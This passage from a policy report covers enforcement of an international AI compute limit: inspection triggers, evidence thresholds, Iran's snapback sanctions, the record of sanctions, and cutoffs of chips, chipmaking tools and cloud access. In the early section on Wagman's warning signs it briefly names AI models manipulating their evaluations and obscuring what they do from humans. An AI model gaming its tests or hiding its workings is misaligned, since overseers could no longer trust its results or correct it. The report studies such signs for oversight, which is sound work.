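A voting rule can make refusing an inspection a violation in itself, so that the other parties can respond without first proving what is inside the facility. The rule cannot physically get inspectors into a facility if a party refuses to admit them.

### Automatic triggers or discretion

An automatic trigger saves time, and no single government has to make the accusation. But it works only on what people can measure. A violator can stay just below the threshold, and a faulty sensor can set off a response against an innocent party. Leaving the decision to human judgment allows for context but lets allies of the accused stall.

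The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, uses scores to open a review but lets people decide the outcome. According to the Basel Institute on Governance, a country can come under FATF review if it is rated low or moderate on at least nine of 11 measures of effectiveness, with at least two rated low. It then typically has a year or more to fix its faults before it appears on a public list.

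Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group, proposes something similar for AI, with an earlier trigger. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and on which steps developers would slow or pause in response. The signs include fast growth in AI research done by AI, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual jumps in chip use, and practices that make it harder for humans to see what a system is doing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards, developers would slow or pause those steps before reaching it. The two governments would not have to trust each other or share values, because neither gains from losing control of such a system.

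Her proposal addresses the risk that a model becomes dangerous without any training run exceeding the compute limit. But outsiders can observe only some of the signs. They can track chip use through purchases and power bills, but a company might be the only witness to a model manipulating its tests. Two rivals could also disagree about whether the same evaluation shows a sharp movement. In an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman suggested independent panels from the public and private sectors as judges. A jump in chip use could then trigger an inspection automatically, while a panel would judge the less measurable signs by a deadline.

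### How much evidence is enough

The right standard depends on what a mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that the accusation is true, W the cost of responding to an innocent party, and M the harm that the response prevents if the party is guilty. Responding is worthwhile when

P > W / (W + M)

Suppose stopping a real violation prevents $1 billion of harm. A mistaken ten-day pause of 10,000 H100s costs about $4.8 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour, so a pause makes sense if the suspected violation is more than 0.5% likely to be real. Destroying the same chips by mistake costs about $310 million at 2025 prices, so destroying them makes sense only if that probability is above 24%. If a mistaken military strike costs $10 billion, the probability must be above 91%.

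On these figures, the standard of proof should rise with the severity of the response, but that conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of harm. Someone who thinks the run threatens $1 trillion of harm would strike at a probability of 1%. M should therefore include only the harm that milder steps would fail to prevent. Milder steps that work then protect against reckless use of force, because they raise the probability needed to justify a strike. If an inspection and a power cut would prevent 99% of the harm, the strike would prevent only the remaining $10 billion, and the required probability would return to 50%.

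The draft sets its standards of evidence poorly. It requires "credible information" before an inspection and "credible evidence" before a military action, which are nearly the same test for the mildest step and the most drastic. It sets no standard for the Council's finding. The OPCW's "reasonable grounds to believe" would be a sensible middle standard for temporary measures, while irreversible ones would need clear and tested proof. The draft's presumption about unauthorised training does help, because the accuser does not have to prove what a run was for.

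### Publishing the response

Deterrence requires potential violators to know roughly what will happen, which they can learn from a published schedule of responses. The schedule also spares officials hours of devising a response and makes it harder for them to treat allies more gently than rivals. Scher and colleagues are open about protective actions for this reason, although they note that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit.

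One argument for keeping penalties ambiguous is that a violator can plan around a known penalty. It can stockpile chips before an expected supply cut, or commit many small breaches that each earn only a warning. Governments may also regret promising a response that looks foolish when a violation occurs. A compromise is to publish the minimum response to each kind of violation and leave the maximum open.

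### A sample ladder

The illustrative ladder below combines the draft's remedies with features of the chemical and financial systems. No government has agreed to it. A case starts at the row that fits the violation, so an openly declared run does not begin with a warning letter.

| Violation | Evidence needed | Automatic first step | Possible response after a finding | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
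| Late declaration | The missed deadline | Letter with a new deadline and an offer of technical help | More frequent inspections | Complete the register and let inspectors check it |
| Undeclared chips | Credible information for an inspection; reasonable grounds for a shutdown | Inspection within 24 hours; chips stay off while inspectors count them | Surrender of the chips, closer monitoring | Account for the chips' origin and move any that remain to a declared site |
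| Covert run | Reasonable grounds for a pause; clear proof for penalties | Power off, storage sealed, emergency Council session | Surrender of the cluster, sanctions | Hand over weights and checkpoints; accept resident inspectors |
| Open run | The state's own announcement, or expulsion of inspectors | Halt to chip supplies and start of pre-agreed sanctions | Further sanctions, a recommendation of protective actions | Stop the run under inspection and put the cluster under outside control |

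The second and third rows depend on cooperation from someone on site. The police can provide that cooperation if a company is hiding the run from its own government. A government that is hiding the run itself will probably refuse to cooperate, and the case then moves to the last row. "Late" declarations also need a limit, perhaps two in a year, after which inspectors treat the missing chips as undeclared.

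### Wrong accusations and the way back

Some accusations will be wrong. Roberts recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after the 1998 attacks on its African embassies and apparently never persuaded critics that the plant had helped make weapons. A government can't undo a mistaken bombing, but it can limit the harm from a mistaken temporary measure. For example, a pause can lapse after ten days unless reviewers who did not order it find reasonable grounds to continue, and a fund set up beforehand can pay the owner for the lost computing time.

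Under the draft, a party can dispute a protective action it considers wrongful, and the Council can impose the same remedies on whoever misused force. But an offender that sits on the Council can presumably veto that finding too. Articles X and XI also lack any penalty for a baseless inspection request. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its Council to consider after each challenge inspection whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and the Council may charge an abusive accuser for the inspection. Since governments are already reluctant to request inspections, an AI agreement should probably charge accusers for bad faith but not for honest mistakes.

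A violator also needs a reason to stop, and it has none if sanctions look permanent, as those on Iraq came to. The FATF publishes what countries must do to leave its grey list, which places them under extra monitoring. Monaco, which joined the list in 2024, had to complete an agreed action plan. In June, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) reported that Monaco's reforms had passed a preliminary review but still faced an on-site assessment. By late November, Monaco and three other countries were off the list, according to *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the DRC* (Prickett, 2026).

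A country that hid chips could follow a similar route, since inspectors can count and watch the chips. A country that finished a prohibited run is harder to readmit, because it may have kept a copy of the weights it surrendered, and its engineers still know how they trained the model. The other parties would have to keep resident inspectors there for years.

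## Prepare sanctions that start without a new vote

When a state openly trains past the limit, nobody needs to investigate, but the training run could still finish before governments agree on sanctions. Governments can avoid this delay by agreeing on the sanctions when they sign the limit, passing the laws each sanction requires in advance, and letting a complaint trigger the sanctions unless the members vote otherwise.

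The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its Executive Council call for sanctions. Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans among the steps to try before force, but neither provision requires governments to impose them.

### What each sanction requires

| Sanction | What to draft | Legal power needed at home | Who has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | Criteria for listing people, companies and agencies | Power to freeze their property, with a quick appeal | Investigators who trace ownership |
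| Exclusion from payments | A list of banks, with exceptions for food and medicine | Power to order banks and payment networks to disconnect them | Treasury and central bank staff |
| Trade ban | A list of goods by customs code, and a rule for existing contracts | Import and export orders, signed but suspended | Customs and licensing officers |
| Visa ban | Criteria covering officials, project leaders and engineers | Power to refuse and cancel visas | Consular and border staff |
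| Loss of shared AI benefits | Contracts that permit suspension, and a list of users who keep access | Little beyond contract law, if the coalition runs the data centres | Operators who can revoke access at any hour |

The legal work differs a lot between countries. An American president can freeze assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act after declaring a national emergency. The EU needs a unanimous decision by its member states and then a regulation. The preamble to *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1975 of 29 September 2025* also cites a joint proposal from the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief. Courts can undo a freeze. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled one against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because the EU had given him no chance to answer the evidence. Officials therefore need a file that they can show to a judge,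 and a good one takes time to assemble.

Excluding banks from payments depends on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries most international payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 because EU law required it to. Visa bans are easy to impose and rarely hurt a government, though they might matter more for AI than for most other policy issues. Scher and colleagues think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds, and some of them will want to work or study abroad.

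Loss of shared benefits is the fastest of the five sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to attract members. If the coalition runs that infrastructure, an operator can suspend a violator's access within minutes. The violator could still run downloaded models on its own chips, and a government that expects to have a much stronger model soon may not care about losing access.

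### How snapback reversed the veto

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments wanted to be able to restore those sanctions without asking Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions as permanent members of the Security Council. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* gave them a way to do it, known as snapback:

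1. A party to the deal took its complaint to a Joint Commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to settle it.
2. Foreign ministers could then have another 15 days. A three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion during the same period, or instead of the ministers' review.
3. The Joint Commission had up to five more days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaining party was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
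5. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
6. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions returned when the 30 days ran out.

A veto normally blocks sanctions. Under snapback, the Security Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto would restore the sanctions. Britain, for example, could restore them alone by filing the complaint and then vetoing continued relief. Russia and China accepted this arrangement in advance when the Council unanimously adopted the resolution that created it (UN, 2015).

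The procedure could take 65 days, and the parties could agree to extend most of the early steps. France, Germany and Britain started it in January 2020. Three weeks later they extended the discussion indefinitely, according to a chart by Iran Watch. *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap-back*, a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post from February 2020, points out that a dissatisfied party could also stop keeping its own promises after the third step.

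Later that year, the United States tried to trigger snapback itself. Because it had left the deal in 2018, most of the Council refused to treat it as a party that could still complain. An AI agreement should therefore state whether a country that has withdrawn or is in breach may start sanctions against others.

### Snapback in 2025

Snapback removed the need for a new vote in favour of sanctions, but a government still had to trigger it. France told the Council that Iran had not carried out its commitments since 2019, so the three European governments waited about six years before triggering snapback. By then the resolution was close to expiring, and the right to restore sanctions would have expired with it on 18 October 2025.

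They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, according to the EEAS's *Iran* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service. Britain said it had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Iran did not accept. South Korea then put forward the resolution to continue sanctions relief because it held the Council's presidency, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 19 September four members voted for the resolution, nine against and two abstained, the UN recorded. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto.

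A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension and lost by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, the time Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) had given.

The EU followed with its own measures on 29 September. Those listed in Xinhua's *EU restores sanctions against Iran* (2025) include travel bans, asset freezes, limits on banks and cargo flights, and a ban on importing Iranian oil and gas. Steptoe's *The EU reimposes nuclear-related sanctions on Iran* counts six legal instruments in the package. The EU could adopt them within two days because officials had known the date for a month. Even so, companies could carry out some existing energy contracts until 1 January 2026, according to Covington's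 *Reimposition of UN-mandated sanctions against Iran and additional EU and UK sanctions* (2025).

### Sanctions without a working committee

Russia and China never accepted that the sanctions had returned. Russia argued in September 2025 that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had no legal grounds to invoke snapback. Britain replied that the resolution required only a party's notification. In December, Iran also argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October and no longer had any legal effect, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

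The dispute soon crippled the body that oversees the sanctions. Snapback had revived the 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it in 2006. The committee has to report to the Council every 90 days, as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains, but it agrees its reports by consensus. Security Council Report (2026) describes how Russia and China objected to the draft report in March and blocked the Council's whole programme of work for that month. The Council still held a discussion about the committee, after an 11–2 vote that Reuters (2026) reported. (Members cannot veto procedural decisions.)

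The Council also could not agree on who should chair the committee. The dispute delayed the appointment of chairs for its other committees, and by August the deadlock had lasted eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China rejected the committee's legitimacy again the next day, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

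A week later the two countries vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel of experts meant to investigate evasion. The panel had never started work because the Council had not approved any of its proposed members (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Britain insisted that the sanctions still bind every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). The United States began looking for a substitute monitoring body outside the Council's control (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

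Snapback therefore removed the power to veto the sanctions but left many ways to obstruct the people who administer them. Governments that already wanted to enforce the sanctions did so. In June 2026, eight of them, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, urged all UN members to apply the sanctions fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

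### What Iran did afterwards

Iran responded to the return of UN sanctions by moving to suspend a new inspection agreement with the IAEA (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). By late 2026, inspectors still had no access to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Before the bombing, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and the IAEA cannot say where it is now.

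It is hard to tell how much of this the sanctions caused. The bombing came three months before snapback, and a wider war began in February 2026. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), but in September AP described the war as a stalemate. In November, Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack. The United States had also restored its own, harsher sanctions in 2018, so the Europeans had relatively little left to threaten. The case is therefore a poor test of what economic pressure can achieve, but it does show that an automatic mechanism can work as written and still not bring the inspectors back.

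### Adapting snapback to compute

A compute agreement would have no old sanctions to restore, but its members could adopt sanctions at signing and immediately suspend them for every member that follows the rules. A complaint would then end the suspension. The delay between the complaint and the sanctions would have to be much shorter than the Council's, because 100,000 H100s can finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days, one day less than the Council's final step alone. A three-day delay would still let members hear the accused before the sanctions begin.

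The same default should protect the committee's staff. If the chair rotates automatically and investigators keep their mandate and budget until members vote to end them, a veto cannot close the office. Members could also restore the sanctions in stages. Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so each European government considering snapback had to weigh the risk of losing the whole deal. Suspending AI access for 30 days while inspectors remain on site is an easier first step.

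However, reversing the veto would let either member of the draft's two-member Council start sanctions alone, perhaps on weak evidence. Russia and China accepted such a rule when it applied to Iran rather than to themselves, and the UN Security Council wrote into Resolution 2231 that the deal set no precedent for any other state.

### How often sanctions work

The best-known evidence on whether sanctions work comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 3rd edition, 2007). It scores 204 episodes from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counts as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. By this standard, 34% succeeded. The rate was about half when the goal was modest and about 30% when the target had to make a major policy change. Giving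 up a frontier training run would presumably count as major.

Robert Pape's "Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work" (1997) re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4%. Pape credited force or the threat of it in 18 of the others. He found that the target never made the concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force, whereas she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contribute to a result. Both success rates depend on judgements about why a government acted, which researchers can dispute case by case.

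*Targeted Sanctions* (2016), a newer study, covers UN sanctions aimed at particular people, companies or goods. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho divided the record since 1991 into 63 episodes. They judged that sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10% of them, but limited what the target could do in a little over a quarter. Limiting a violator of a compute agreement could be very useful, especially if it needs more equipment for its next run.

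All these counts leave out governments that never cheated because they feared sanctions. Nicholas Miller looked for them in "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014), using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by passing laws that cut off aid to countries that traded in certain nuclear technology outside international safeguards. After that, states that depended on the United States for trade or security became less likely to start weapons programmes. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way. Miller argues that this is because vulnerable states had already been deterred, so the governments that were sanctioned were isolated ones with little to lose.

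This is probably the most useful finding for AI, though it comes from statistics on a small number of nuclear programmes, and other things also changed in the 1970s, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The finding suggests that sharing AI benefits both rewards members and makes them dependent on something the coalition can later threaten to withdraw. Some governments will respond by building their own alternatives, as Russia and China did with payment networks.

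### North Korea built weapons under sanctions

North Korea had little trade with the United States to lose. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and repeatedly tightened them as it carried out five more tests by September 2017. The early rounds dealt mainly with arms, luxury goods and nuclear and missile equipment. The Council didn't move against the wider economy until 2016 and 2017, when it banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped imports of refined fuel. North Korea's exports fell by more than 80% in 2018.

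North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite sanctions. In early 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads. Ships passed fuel to one another at sea to avoid inspection, and North Korean hackers stole cryptocurrency worth billions of dollars. Russia's veto in March 2024 ended the UN's expert monitoring, and 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team.

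A defender of sanctions could fairly say that the severe ones on North Korea came ten years too late, after the country had already tested several bombs. The same delay would also be too long for AI, because it would far outlast any training run.

### Use sanctions to deter, not to stop a run

Even successful sanctions worked slowly. UN sanctions on Iran began in December 2006, and the nuclear deal came eight and a half years later, by which time Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. Pressure increased sharply when the EU's oil embargo took full effect in July 2012. Iran's oil exports roughly halved, and it also elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to negotiate. It signed an interim deal in November 2013, 17 months after the embargo took full effect. That is still far longer than the 289 days that 10,000 H100s need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

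If sanctions take effect only after the run ends, the violator keeps its model and the higher penalties in the earlier table apply. With 90% detection, the penalty must exceed 5.6 times the gain if members argue over each case and sanction only a fifth of the violations they detect. If sanctions start by default and take effect in 90% of detected cases, 1.2 times the gain is enough. Removing the vote is worthwhile mainly because it makes the penalty more certain.

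Sanctions can also make further training more expensive. After one prohibited run, a state will want replacement parts, electricity and money for the next, and a coalition can raise the price of all three for years. (Embargoes on the chips themselves need separate preparations.) But a government that values the first finished model highly enough will pay the higher prices.

### How sanctions fail, and the early signs

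Goods often reach a sanctioned country through a third country. After the EU restricted trade with Russia in 2022, EU exports to Kyrgyzstan multiplied, although Kyrgyzstan's economy changed far less. Customs officers can look for such jumps, and for buyers founded only a few weeks earlier. Payments leave similar traces. In September 2026 the United States sanctioned two companies, BitBank and Pishtaz Simorgh, that it accused of moving Iranian funds through digital currency, AP reported. The EU only gave itself the power to restrict exports to countries that help Russia evade sanctions in June 2023. A compute agreement could include that power from the start.

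Exemptions are harder to avoid, because some are humane and others are needed to reach agreement. Resolution 2231 protected contracts signed before the sanctions returned, if the business was otherwise lawful. A violator could exploit such a rule by signing years of equipment orders the week before it starts training. A rush of long contracts is therefore a warning sign, as are orders for exempt goods well beyond what civilians could use. Members could require every contract for data-centre equipment to include a clause cancelling it when sanctions begin, and keep the exemptions for food, medicine and safety.

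Support for sanctions can fade even when they start automatically. American law required the president to punish India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests of May 1998, and Bill Clinton imposed sanctions on India two days after its first test. By July, Congress had exempted farm credits because American wheat growers feared losing sales to Pakistan. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions. In September 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, George W. Bush lifted nearly all that remained, though neither India nor Pakistan had given up its nuclear weapons.

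Such a decline is usually visible as it happens. Members apply for more waivers, stop adding names to the sanctions lists, file reports late, or leave a committee without a chair, as the Security Council did with the 1737 Committee. A compute agreement could require governments to publish these figures every quarter, and require a vote to grant a waiver rather than to refuse one.

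## Prepare to cut off chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing

A few companies dominate the supply of training compute, so governments can withhold it from a violator more directly than they can withhold money. The effect of cutting off supply depends mostly on whether the violator already has its chips.

### Where the supply chain is narrow

A company such as Nvidia, which has no chip factories of its own, designs the AI chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the design onto silicon wafers using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, whose very short-wavelength light can draw the smallest features. The processor then goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working.

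Koopmanschap and Barten point out that very few companies make advanced AI chips or the key equipment and components for them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and no other company packages them at a comparable scale. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The times in the table are rough estimates based partly on how past controls worked.

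| Supply | Main companies | Governments with legal power | Time to stop deliveries | Time until a violator feels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, smaller providers | The provider's home country and the data centre's host | Minutes | None, if the run uses rented chips |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | United States | A day | Until it needs more chips |
| Processors and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | Days for new orders, months for those in production | Months |
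| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Days | Until chipmakers use up their stockpiles |
| Chipmaking machines, parts and servicing | ASML, American and Japanese toolmakers | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Days | Years |

The United States appears in most rows because of its foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain foreign goods if their makers used American technology. When the United States tightened the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, but a grace period let it deliver existing ones until mid-September. Later controls have taken effect faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would immediately need a licence to export the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market.

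If the United States were the violator, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to use their own laws against a country they rely on for defence.

A treaty body has no licensing officers, so each of these governments would have to impose the cutoff itself, ideally on the same day as the others. They could sign the orders when they join the treaty and keep them suspended until a violation is detected, as with sanctions. A long public warning lets the buyer stock up. As Dutch controls on older lithography machines approached and then took effect, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in early 2024, although weak demand elsewhere also contributed.

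### Ending a rented run

Cloud providers already measure how much computing each customer uses. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) notes that providers can in principle revoke access in real time. Of the three cutoffs, only this one can stop a training run in progress. The provider should also lock the customer's storage, which holds the model's checkpoints.

The legal power to cut off cloud computing is less clear than the power to stop a shipment. American export law deals mainly with goods, software and technical information that cross borders, but a foreign customer can use chips in Virginia without moving anything physical. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export controls to cloud computing. For data centres abroad, governments can attach conditions to the sale of the chips, such as screening users and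 restricting the chips to approved locations. An expert group that Tang and Tran consulted thought this was "quite doable".

Providers also have to know whose run it is. Chinese companies have reportedly rented restricted chips through intermediaries. A violator could also divide its work among many accounts, and the same group warned that splitting a job across ten clusters might force governments to set the reporting threshold ten times lower. Under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, providers would then have to notice jobs of 10^23 FLOP, which take 1,000 H100s about three days each. To connect those jobs, providers would have to compare customers' payments, timing and patterns of use, which would expose information about many researchers and businesses that had done nothing wrong. Splitting the job would also slow the violator's training, because the links between clusters are slow.

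A customer that fears losing access to cloud computing has a reason to buy chips instead. Small members of a coalition might agree to depend on data centres that the coalition runs, but larger members probably wouldn't.

### Chips already installed

Stopping sales does nothing to the chips a violator already has. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. If China put a tenth of those chips into one training run, and each did half as much computation as an H100, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 52 days.

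Chips break, so a cluster without spare parts will eventually shrink. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and attributes 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The true loss was probably smaller, because technicians can restart or repair some chips after a fault.

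If 9% of chips fail each year, a cluster with no spares still has three quarters of its chips after three years and half after a little over seven. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take about 301 days, compared with 289 if no chips failed. Even at five times that failure rate, it would take about 392 days. These figures leave out failures of switches, cables and power supplies, but other manufacturers make most of those parts, and a violator can take parts from one server to repair another.

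If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a cluster that loses 9% of its chips over a year will still be effectively 2.7 times as powerful at the end of it. Cutting off supplies alone will therefore not weaken an existing cluster soon enough to be useful.

A cutoff helps more against a violator that is still acquiring chips. Suppose a state starts a 10^26 FLOP run with 20,000 H100s and adds another 10,000 each month. The run would take 85 days, or 145 if suppliers stop all deliveries on the first day. That gives inspectors or negotiators two more months, provided that smugglers do not replace the missing deliveries. A state that needs 100,000 chips and has only 2,000 may have to give up the project.

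### Machines, parts and servicing

A country that cannot buy new chipmaking machines cannot easily expand its chip industry or move to more advanced chips, but its existing factories keep working. Their machines need replacement parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, so a ban on servicing affects machines already installed. Such a ban can start quickly. In October 2022, days after new American rules restricted what US citizens and residents could do for advanced Chinese chip factories, ASML told its American staff to stop servicing customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from a major Chinese memory factory.

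How fast chip output would fall after a cutoff is hard to predict, because factories hold spare parts, local engineers learn to do repairs, and other suppliers copy the simpler components. The decline would probably take months or years, and every chip the factory makes in the meantime adds to the stock.

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has not allowed it. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes some layers of each chip several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020 and returned to the market in 2023 with a phone processor that SMIC had made this way. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought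 2030 was more realistic.

The ban on EUV sales has therefore delayed China by years without stopping it. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says China cannot make its own chips without the most critical foreign machines and parts, and probably won't be able to for years. That may be true of the best chips, but Chinese factories already make AI processors in large numbers.

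### American controls on China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules several times. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has more memory. The licensing terms followed in January 2026. Tang and Tran explain that sales to China may not exceed half the volume of equivalent sales in the United States, that the seller must identify remote users, and that the chips must pass through an American testing laboratory, which makes them liable to a 25% tariff. They also doubt that American officials could check how the chips are used in China.

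Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials licensed the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That is more than three quarters as many chips as Epoch AI attributes to China. About 30% of the licensed chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

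In July, however, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). AsiaOne reported that several Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them. Even so, 10,000 H200s are enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit on training compute within days.

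Part of the reason is that Beijing has also restricted imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approves some purchases only if the buyer also takes Chinese chips, and that it has told companies to avoid foreign ones unless strictly necessary. A government that already limits its purchases has less to lose from a cutoff, which weakens the threat of one. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that China didn't want the chips, and that Washington offered them for little in return because it feared trade disruption.

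It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked. China has only about 5.5% of the chips in Epoch AI's count, which is consistent with the controls having kept its stock small. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), two chairmen said after a classified briefing that controls on chips and equipment had strengthened the American lead. The chairmen support tighter controls, and the evidence they saw is secret. They also complained of smuggling and remote access, and Epoch AI's count may miss chips that China gets by either route.

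China's domestic chip production is growing but still limited. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January terms would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make in 2026. Chinese output would therefore be under 500,000. The controls have slowed the growth of China's computing power, which is useful to a coalition that wants longer breakout times. But they were meant to preserve an American lead, and they never had to stop a particular training run.

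### The 2027 defence bill

Members of Congress have been trying to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip exports to adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, including a two-year ban on sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would require companies to check where their exported chips are.

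In July, all three were due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's bill, with the Blackwell ban cut to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Jim Banks's office. It also reported significant opposition from the technology industry. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee.

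A scandal in November increased support for the measures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down for 11 days after admitting an affair, reportedly with an executive whom the US government believes spied for China. CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that the Speaker of the House saw growing consensus for limiting chip exports. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that the proposed Senate package would still ban exports of certain very powerful chips and require security mechanisms on others.

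None of the three measures was law at the start of December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI advocacy group, gives at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because Trump wants its military spending.

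The MATCH Act may be the most useful of the three for enforcing a compute limit over the long term, because chipmaking machines and parts come from several countries and a ban by only one of them leaves gaps. The Blackwell ban could make bargaining harder. Unless the final law includes a waiver, a president could not offer those chips to China in return for an agreement until the ban expired.

### Threatening to throttle China's AI

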